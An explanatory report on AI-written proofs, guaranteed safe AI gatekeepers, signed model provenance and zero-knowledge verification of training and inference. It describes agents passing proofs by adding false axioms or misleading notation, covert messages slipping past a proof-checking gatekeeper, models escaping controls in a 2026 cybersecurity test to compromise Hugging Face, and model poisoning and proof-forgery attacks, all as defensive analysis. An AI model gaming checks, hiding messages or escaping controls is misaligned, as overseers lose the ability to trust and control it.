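Models' ability to write proofs about code improved quickly in 2026. VeriContest, a benchmark published that May, contains 1,007 competitive-programming problems. Given the code and the specification, GPT-5.5, the best model tested, wrote an acceptable proof on the first attempt for 13.95% of problems. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems that their tool derived from the benchmark. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. In a second run, a cheaper model tried each theorem first, and Opus tried those it failed to prove. This run also proved every theorem, at a recorded cost of $643, although some sessions left no usage record.

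The jump from 14% to 100% overstates the improvement in the models. The agents could submit each proof up to 40 times and read the checker's errors between attempts, while the earlier figure is for a single attempt. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 (36%) on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Feedback from the checker evidently accounts for much of the gain. The model itself also seems better, since 36% on these problems is well above 14% on the whole benchmark. However, the reference proofs had been public since May, so it may have seen them. That concern is weaker for the Lean proofs, because none existed before.

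Agents have also helped with much larger proofs. De Moura reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent formalised the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are, in three weeks and 25,000 lines of Lean. An earlier formalisation had taken dozens of people over a year. According to a 2026 talk by the Lean project, Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify a safety checker for the programming language Move. This took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

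Kleppmann expects falling costs to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. Writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects a faulty proof and the model can try again. De Moura goes further and wants to rebuild the most widely used software, such as cryptography, databases and compilers, from open-source components with proofs. Engineers would spend more time on specifications. De Moura suggests that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one. For the sorting function, the buyer could write a program that repeatedly takes out the smallest remaining number, and the model would prove that its faster version always gives the same result.

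### What a correct proof can hide

Proofs that are easy to produce do not help much if they prove the wrong property. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks conditions attached to the code. They reproduced a published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of 164 small programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones placed no condition on the result. The method's prompt had supplied only test cases, which Dafny assumes to hold during verification. For most programs, the verifier had therefore confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish running.

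Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition that referred to a separate specification. This is a rough measure because useful conditions can also be written directly in the code, but at most another 3.4% of the programs had one of that kind. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to a specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests, which suggests that their specifications did not capture the task.

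Writing specifications is now harder for models than proving that code meets them. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an adequate specification from a plain description for 48% of problems, and it completed the specification, code and proof together for 5%. The 100% result started from specifications that experts had already reviewed.

Testing a specification on cases with known answers helps here too. Such a test would show that the first sorting theorem accepts [] as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2]. Serbanuta and colleagues checked 658 of their 1,007 restated specifications by running them on correct and deliberately wrong cases. They reviewed most of the rest by other means and found no errors, but for one group of 178 they reviewed only a sample of 40.

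Specifications can also be correct but incomplete. In an experiment that de Moura describes, Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that, for files under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. The evidence that the Lean version behaves like zlib comes from the library's tests.

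An agent can also make a proof pass by adding an assumption. Lean allows a file to declare an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. The agent that wrote the empty-list function could add

```
axiom keeps_items (xs : List Nat) : (mySort xs).Perm xs
```

and use it to "prove" the full sorting specification. The axiom is false, because an empty list is not a rearrangement of [1], and from a false axiom Lean can prove anything, including 1 + 1 = 3. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and Serbanuta and colleagues reject any proof that uses more than Lean's three standard ones. They also require the theorem to match the original byte for byte. This matters because Lean files can define new notation, which could make a theorem appear to state something it does not.

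The checker may also contain errors. The issue tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, contains more than 80 reports of ways to prove a contradiction, most now closed. The Lean project encourages people to write independent kernels and compare their results, since a difference means that at least one kernel has a bug.

Finally, the program in the proof may differ from the program that runs. Amrollahi and colleagues mention a fault that remained in Java's binary search for nearly a decade. The sum of two large positions could exceed the largest number the machine could store. A proof that treated numbers as unlimited would not have revealed this overflow. Rust-Prover models overflows as errors, but its users must still trust its translation from Rust. Serbanuta and colleagues ran translated versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and all the results agreed with the originals. This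 is good evidence that the translator is correct, but it comes from testing rather than proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. A specification for a sorting function only relates inputs to outputs. A rule such as "never overload the power grid" concerns the consequences of an output, so a proof also needs a description of how the grid responds. The proposal therefore has three parts:

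- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of an overload.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, explains in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* how this could work for a large model that nobody can verify directly. The model submits each proposed action with a proof that the action is safe. A simple gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails.

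Even a safe action could carry a hidden message if the model had many safe actions to choose from. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the model's solution is the only correct one. The model could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Sorting a list of numbers has only one correct result, but few practical planning problems do.

### Can an inexact model support a guarantee?

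The main objection is that nobody has a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules, and that accurate data about starting conditions would be very hard to get. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposed biological guarantees would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) adds that if the world model is wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic.

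Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. Suppose there is at most a 0.1% chance at each step that the model is wrong. A plan proved safe for 100 steps then has at least a 0.999^100, or about 90%, chance of being safe in reality. For 1,000 steps, this guarantee falls to about 37%. The 0.1% has to come from data or judgement, because the verifier cannot prove it.

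Ammann argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In case the model is wrong, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares predictions with observations and switches to a cautious backup system when they diverge.

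Hatfield-Dodds responded that useful models of this kind are not feasible, called the proposal "vaporware", and said monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The last point is too strong, since a guarantee that depends on a model is still useful, and a monitor can detect when the model fails. But the broader criticism holds for biology. The claim that the protein test covers every route to infection is a scientific hypothesis, and no proof about the model can establish it.

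The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. In Omohundro's proposal, a safety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine cannot make any others. It would not have to show which sequences are harmless, so it would mostly concern software and hardware, which engineers can model far better than a human body.

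### What the funded programme changed

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led the programme until Ammann took over. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped such a demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

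In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, says that the £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. It states that rapid AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available.

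The programme runs until the end of 2027, so its results are incomplete. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun testing tools with companies. ARIA does not report a deployed AI system with the kind of guarantee that the 2024 proposal described. Its newer projects are at an early stage. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified security products, with a deadline of 31 October 2026 for one batch of proposals. Hatfield-Dodds supports the verified-software part of the agenda, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

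## Signed records of data, code and weights

A buyer can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, but cannot tell from a model's weights where they came from or what data they were trained on. Buyers therefore depend on records that people and programs sign while they build the model.

### How a signed record is made

The publisher first hashes every file in the release, even the small ones, because a changed tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) can alter a model's answers as much as changed weights can. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash. In the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), a single signature covers the whole manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one manifest can list weights, settings,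 tokenizers and datasets. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model.

A manifest identifies files but does not record how they were produced. In-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain, adds that information. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes the three parts of an in-toto statement. The subject is the list of files with their hashes, the predicate type is the kind of claim, and the predicate is the claim itself, such as "this training job produced these files". The signer puts the statement and its signature in an envelope.

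A verifier must be able to connect the signing key to its owner. Keys that stay in use for years may be lost or stolen, so the signing service Sigstore offers temporary ones. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The signer signs with the key and then discards it. A public log records the signature and the time, so a verifier can later confirm that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid.

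The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. For four entries with hashes h1 to h4,

```
root = h( h(h1, h2), h(h3, h4) )
```

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and h(h1, h2). The verifier computes the root and compares it with the published one. Such a proof needs only 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. Changing an old entry would change the root, so the operator could not hide the change from anyone who had kept an earlier root. Publishers can also find signatures that someone else made in their name, but only if they search the log.

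### One fine-tuned model, link by link

Suppose a company adapts an open-weight model to summarise discharge letters for a hospital. It downloads the base weights, licenses a dataset of letters, trains on a rented platform and releases the result. The platform's statement might look like this, with simplified fields and shortened hashes:

```
type:        in-toto statement
subject:     letters-model weights    sha256 c41f...
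predicate:   SLSA provenance
  builder:       training platform T
  parameters:    3 epochs, learning rate 0.00001
  dependencies:  base weights         sha256 9a07...
                 dataset              sha256 52be...
                 training code        commit e8d3...
```

The hospital works backwards from the files it received:

| Record | Signer | What the hospital checks |
|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint | The company | Its files match the signed manifest, and the signer is the company |
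| Training job | The platform | The subject, c41f, is the weights file in the release, and the hospital trusts this platform |
| Dataset | The data supplier | The supplier's signed manifest has the hash 52be |
| Base weights | The original publisher | The publisher's signed manifest has the hash 9a07 |

If the company started from a tampered copy of the base weights, the hash in the training record would differ from the one the publisher signed. If someone replaced the checkpoint after training, the hash c41f would not match the released file's hash. The hospital can check the dataset's hash without seeing any patient's letter.

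The hospital must also know whose signatures to expect, because otherwise it would learn only that somebody had signed the file. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows, the verifier supplies the model, its signature, the expected identity and the service that confirms that identity.

The value of the training record depends heavily on who wrote it, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades records on this basis. Build Level 1 requires only that a record exist, and the company may have written it. Level 2 requires a hosted platform to generate and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate each job and keep the signing key away from the job's own code, so the company could not forge the record without breaking into the platform. The hospital still has to trust the platform, unless it has separate evidence that the recorded training happened.

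The AI profile of SPDX and CycloneDX's machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) are standard formats for listing a model's datasets, software frameworks and settings. If researchers discover poisoned documents in a dataset, a company that keeps these lists can quickly find every model it trained on that dataset.

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that these formats document a model's history without cryptographic verification. A company can sign the list, but the signature only shows who signed it and that it hasn't changed since. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes a tool that labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so readers can at least see which entries rest on the supplier's word.

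### When users run a compressed copy

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four. The original signature does not cover this copy because its bytes are different. A third party usually makes the copy and can sign it, but a dishonest one could just as easily sign a copy with a backdoor.

A verifier could repeat the compression and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. None recorded everything needed to reproduce the file exactly. The file format has no field for the compiler and processor settings, and none of the models' documentation listed them. By comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of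 Linux.

The missing details matter because compression involves floating-point sums, which different machines round differently. Liu and Tsai studied four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, but could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the documentation alone. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five matched on ARM processors.

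One compiler setting made the compression output identical on every machine tested and worsened the model's predictions by only 0.06%. If publishers adopted it, any mismatch would be evidence of tampering. Without it, a verifier has to tolerate small differences, so random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed. A targeted change to the embeddings evaded the statistical test. An exact match would show only that no one tampered with the weights during compression, so it would not rule out a backdoor in the original weights, which the compressed copy would also contain.

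### What it costs to hash a large model

Signing takes almost no time because the signature covers only a short hash, but computing that hash requires reading the whole model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters) took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At four bytes per parameter, this is about 250 megabytes per second. At that rate, hashing a model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each would take a little over two hours. Downloading it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than four hours, so checking it once on arrival is practical.

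A single check may not be enough, because someone can alter the files afterwards. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, and they therefore want systems to check a model every time it loads. But ordinary hashing processes a file in sequence and forces the model through the main processor, which fast loading methods bypass.

Their tool, Sentry, computes the hashes on the graphics processor after the model is loaded there. It uses constructions such as Merkle trees, which let thousands of threads hash separate pieces at once. Sentry hashed models up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor, and datasets up to 180 times as fast. It can also hash each layer separately, so if the company in the example claimed to have trained only the last few layers, an auditor could confirm that the others still matched the base model.

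### Who signs models

Liu and Tsai note that NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, and free tools let any publisher do the same. No one appears to have published the share of public models that are signed. Hubs do not seem to have made signing routine. Google (2023) was working to have them put badges on signed models, but Google (2025) still described building signing into hub uploads as a plan.

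Signing is uncommon even for source code, where the tools are much older. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded changes to code. Most models also lack simpler records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named any training dataset. For most public models, then, a verifier could not start to follow the chain in the hospital example.

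### Records about data

A dataset's hash identifies its bytes, but a buyer also needs to know how the data was collected and what the law allows. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard document in which creators state why they made a dataset, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. A datasheet's reliability depends on the creators because they supply the answers.

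Licence information for datasets is often missing or wrong. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and the error rate in the licence labels was over 50%. An ingredient list that copies its licences from such a site would repeat these errors, and signing the list would not correct them.

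The audit in *Permissive-Washing* followed supply chains from datasets through models to applications. It found no licence file for 96.5% of 3,338 datasets and 93.4% of 6,664 models, compared with 39.8% of applications. The creator may still have named a licence in a label or description, so a missing file does not mean that the work is unlicensed. But common permissive licences such as MIT require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and copyright notice, and a label reading "MIT" does not satisfy that condition.

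The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, has them list the main public datasets, the types of licensed and user data, and the websites from which they collected text, though large providers need to list only the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A provider that collected text from a million domains could leave out 900,000 of them, so a small publisher often could not tell from the list whether a model had been trained on its site.

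The summary is a description in words and does not have to include hashes, so nobody can match it to a particular training run the way the hospital matched 52be to the supplier's manifest. A provider could make the summary easier to check by signing a manifest of the training data before training and keeping the data for an auditor. The auditor could then confirm that the summary describes the files in the manifest, but not that the provider used no other files.

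### Which incidents signatures would have stopped

In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J, to give a false answer about the first person on the moon. As a demonstration, it uploaded the edited model, PoisonGPT, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter away from the real developer, EleutherAI. Google argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because the altered model either fails verification or can be traced to the attacker. This holds for a user who checks for EleutherAI's identity, but an attacker could also register the misspelled name with a signing service, and a user who copied that name into the check would see a valid signature.

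Researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed in 2025 that after an author deleted a Hugging Face account, someone else could sometimes register the old name and upload a different model at the same address. Programs that downloaded the model by name would then receive the new one. Comparing the downloaded file's hash with a record of the original's would expose the switch, as would checking its signature against the original author's key.

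Signatures would have helped less with models that were malicious from the start. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code. Some used Python's pickle format, which can run code when a user loads the file, and one opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. The uploader of such a model can give it a valid signature, so users need a scanner, a safer file format, or a rule to accept only models from signers they already trust.

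Datasets can also change. Some are only lists of web addresses, and Gan and Ghodsi describe research showing that an attacker could buy an expired domain and replace its content. If the dataset's creator had listed a hash of each item, the download program could reject anything that had changed.

Signatures are particularly useful when an attacker breaks into a model hub. Kainan and Hershman describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test escaped their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face. An intruder who controls a hub can replace both a model and the hash displayed beside it. A user who knows the publisher's identity from another source can still detect the replacement, because the intruder can't sign it without the publisher's key.

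A valid signature shows who vouched for which bytes, but not that the signed statement is true or, as Kainan and Hershman add, complete. The company in the example could leave an unlicensed dataset out of a record it wrote itself. If the data supplier signed the letters after an attacker had inserted poisoned documents, every check in the hospital's table would still succeed.

### What the cryptographic findings of late 2026 mean

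All these records are also trustworthy only if nobody can forge their signatures. By default, Sigstore's signing tools use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method, with the 256-bit curve P-256. A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge such signatures, so publishers will eventually have to replace them. The main official replacement is ML-DSA, whose security depends on certain problems about mathematical lattices being hard to solve.

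Two discoveries have raised questions about these methods. One is a quantum attack on some lattice problems, which Anthropic published on 30 November. A panel of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs far more computation against ML-DSA than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to the new standards. NIST (2026) also remains confident in the standards.

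The other discovery is still secret. On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting classified systems, announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, but it did not name the methods. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US government bodies said the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

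The NSA advises operators to check for cryptographic methods that are not on its approved lists. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes examples that include ECDSA with curves other than P-384 and P-521, which covers Sigstore's default. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and the list would have been much the same without a new attack. Hurst's more cautious reading of the text seems right. As of 5 December, no official statement has confirmed or ruled out that anyone can forge the signatures on model records.

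If such forgery became practical, the most valuable targets would be the keys that Sigstore keeps in use for years, because someone who could forge its certificates could sign a model in any publisher's name. As Hurst explains, adding a new, stronger authority would not protect any program that still trusts the old one.

Older records could survive if their owners act in time. The passage that Garrett quotes mentions only public-key methods, not hash functions, so independent copies of a log's old roots would still show which entries existed before the attack. A publisher can re-sign an existing manifest with ML-DSA and log the new signature without changing the model. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level takes 4,627 bytes, compared with about 70 for ECDSA on P-256, but the difference is trivial beside gigabytes of weights.

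In October, NIST set out its plan in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates elliptic-curve and RSA signatures of every approved size after 2030. People may still use deprecated signatures but must accept some risk. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST now promises a faster schedule. Until it appears, a publisher can follow CIRG's advice to combine methods with different mathematical foundations. If a model carries both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature and the verifier requires both, a forger has to break both.

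## Evidence that a model was trained or run as stated

Even if every signature on the hospital's training record is valid, the hospital has only the platform's word that the recorded job took place. Someone who pays for answers from a remote model has a similar problem, because the provider could be running a smaller model than the one it declared. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides such claims by stage. A provider may claim that the weights came from the declared training, that a test score came from the declared model and data, or that an answer came from the declared model. Researchers call the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier.

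A verifier can ask for a cryptographic proof, repeat part of the work, rely on a report signed by a chip, or compare fingerprints of the model's internal values. Repeating the work usually requires access to the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof keeps them secret, but producing one takes far more computation.

### How a zero-knowledge proof covers a network

The prover starts by committing to the weights. Suppose one unit has the weights 2, 1, 3 and 2. A common type of commitment is

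```
C = 2·G1 + 1·G2 + 3·G3 + 2·G4 + ρ·H
```

where G1 to G4 and H are public points on an elliptic curve and ρ is a secret random number. The random term hides the weights completely. To pass off other weights as the committed ones, the prover would have to solve a problem that is infeasible for ordinary computers but not for a large quantum computer. If the undisclosed findings that the NSA announced in December affect elliptic curves, they could affect these commitments too. Commitments built from hashes avoid the risk. When Xia and colleagues compared the two types on one transformer block, the hash-based proof was about seven times as large but took a third less time to produce, though the two also used different number systems.

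Most of a network's work consists of weighted sums, which the prover verifies with a protocol called sumcheck. Suppose the unit receives the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the prover claims that the weighted sum is 21. Label the four positions with two bits, s and t. The inputs X and weights W then follow the formulas

```
X(s, t) = 1 + 2s + t
W(s, t) = 2 + s − t
```

At the positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), X has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and W has the values 2, 1, 3 and 2. The claim is that X·W sums to 21 over these positions.

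1. The prover adds up X·W over t and sends the result as a polynomial in s, p(s) = 4 + 9s + 4s². The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 4 + 17 = 21.
2. The verifier picks a random value for s, say 5, and computes p(5) = 149.
3. The prover sends X·W at s = 5 as a polynomial in t, q(t) = 77 − 4t − t². The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 77 + 72 = 149.
4. The verifier picks a random value for t, say 3, and computes q(3) = 56.
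5. The verifier works out X(5, 3) = 14 from the known inputs. The prover opens the commitment at the same point to prove that W(5, 3) = 4. Since 14 × 4 = 56, the verifier accepts.

If the prover had claimed 22, it would have needed a false polynomial such as 4 + 10s + 4s², which passes the check in step 1 because 4 + 18 = 22. But this polynomial matches the true one only at s = 0. At s = 5 it gives 154 instead of 149. The prover then has to defend another false number in the next round, and finally one that contradicts the committed weights. Two different quadratics agree at most at two values of s. Real systems choose each random value from about 10^76 possibilities, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

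Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The prover can derive the random values by hashing its earlier messages, which lets anyone check the proof later without exchanging messages with the prover. Extra random terms keep the messages from revealing anything about the weights.

Sumcheck does not directly handle functions such as ReLU. For these, both parties use a public table of every permitted input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. Suppose the table covers ReLU for whole numbers from −2 to 2, and the network applied ReLU to −1, 2 and 2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and both parties merge each pair into the single number input + 10 × output. The table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11, 22, and the pairs in use become −1, 22, 22. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and the prover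 shows that

```
1/(5 − 1) + 1/(5 + 22) + 1/(5 + 22)  =  1/(5 − 1) + 2/(5 + 22)
```

The left side has a term for each use, and the right side has a term for each table entry, multiplied by how often the prover used that entry. If the prover had claimed that ReLU(2) = 1, the left side would contain 1/(5 + 12), which matches no entry. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can verify them even when there are millions of terms. The exponentials in softmax would need an impossibly large table, so *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each input into five parts, looks up each part in a table of 65,536 entries, and multiplies the results.

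The full proof works backwards from the model's output. At each layer, it turns a claim about the layer's output into claims about the layer's input and weights. The only claims left at the end are about the prompt, which the verifier knows, and data the prover has committed to.

### What proofs of inference cost

Proving is slow partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the network. Xia and colleagues list what the developers of various systems report:

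| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 graphics processor | 0.39 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Ordinary processors | 0.69–0.94 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Ordinary processors | 0.30 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 graphics processor | 0.019 s |

zkLLM takes just under 15 minutes to prove one pass over a 2,048-token prompt, and the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. Attestable's system works directly with 8-bit integers and proves 53 tokens per second. The systems' hardware and settings differ too much to compare them closely, but a 20-fold speedup on a larger model suggests that 15 minutes is no longer the best achievable time.

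Anyone who relies on a proof must also trust the proving software. When Xia and colleagues tested a refactored public version of zkLLM, they found that the code did not tie the values of the weights to the proved claim, so someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass.

A valid proof shows only that the committed weights produced the answer. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the advertised architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid, but the customer gets worse answers. To rule this out, the customer needs separate evidence that the committed weights perform well, such as a signed statement from a laboratory that tested them.

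### Proofs of fine-tuning and of its results

A proof of a training step must cover the forward pass, the calculation of how each weight should change, and the weight update. Liao and colleagues produced such proofs for low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices whose product is added to them. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step on one training example took 122 to 249 seconds, and verifying it took under four seconds.

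The prover also needed 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the intermediate values. If every step needs its own commitments, a run of 1,000 such steps would take three to nine days to prove on one graphics processor. Xia and colleagues say the reported proving time is about a thousand times that of an ordinary step. In their own measurements on a model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio was 5,000 to 11,000, depending on the input length, and verification took 12 to 40 seconds.

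A separate proof for every training step would also be awkward to store and check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes folding the proofs of all steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to verify. It reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, but Xia and colleagues found no model size stated for this figure, so it is hard to compare with the other proving times.

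Such a certificate would show that training on the committed data with the declared settings turned the starting weights into the released ones, but not how the starting weights were produced or whether the supplier described the data honestly.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid proving the training steps and instead prove how well the finished model performs. The order of events is essential:

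1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and an acceptable range.
2. The company commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the company.
4. The company runs the model on them and proves the resulting score.

Because the company commits before it sees the texts, it cannot tune the model to them. The proof requires only a forward pass, so the computation it needs does not depend on how long the training took. By comparison, a system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove a single training iteration of an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

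For a 512-token text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. These figures are estimates made by adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations on synthetic numbers, with some values interpolated. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the company can reuse that commitment in later audits.

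The method proves how well a trained model performs, not how it was trained. Suppose the company that adapted a model to summarise discharge letters proves that it has a low error on medical text. The hospital learns that the model predicts such text well, but the company could still have trained it on letters it had no right to use, or copied the model from a competitor. A good score on a few texts is also weak statistical evidence. For the earlier bound of 0.1%, 3,000 tests without a failure would be enough, but proving their results at 131 seconds each would take about four and a half days.

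### Repeating part of the training

A verifier with access to the weights and data can repeat some of the training instead. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes that the trainer save checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals, together with the settings, a list of the examples used in each interval, and signatures of those examples. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next, and compares the result with the saved weights. The method was originally meant to show that someone claiming to own a model had done the work of training it.

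When a verifier repeats the training, the resulting weights never match the recorded ones exactly, because graphics processors introduce small random differences. The verifier therefore has to accept any result within some tolerance, which forgers can exploit. Suppose a thief has a stolen model whose weights lie 10 units from a random starting point, and the tolerance is 0.1. The thief invents 200 checkpoints, spaced about 0.05 apart on a straight line from the starting point to the stolen weights, and lists altered training examples that barely change the weights. When the verifier trains from any checkpoint on these examples, the weights hardly move, so they end up within 0.1 of the next checkpoint and the forgery passes.

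Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that an earlier attack of this kind succeeded only because its designers had assumed a loose check. That check let the weights differ by 10% after 100 steps, and the attack failed when Fang and colleagues tightened the limit to 1% after 10 steps. But they then built forgeries that worked under a range of settings and took a fraction of the computation the earlier attack needed. In the original scheme, the verifier saves computation by repeating only the largest updates, which lets a forger steer it towards updates that will pass. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how training behaves, including how random differences build up.

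Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, aim to establish which data produced a model, even if the trainer is willing to spend more on a forgery than on honest training. Their protocol makes some forgeries much harder by requiring the trainer to derive the starting weights and data order from a hash of all the examples. Changing a single example changes both, so the trainer cannot start close to a stolen model or design examples that push the weights in a chosen direction.

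The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint predicts the examples listed just before it unusually well. A model predicts text it has just trained on better than comparable text it has not seen, and this advantage gradually fades. Checkpoints fabricated by linear interpolation lack this pattern. If the trainer joins two separate runs, the model's memory of earlier data stops abruptly at the join. Testing 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the computation used for training. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the test could detect when the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment.

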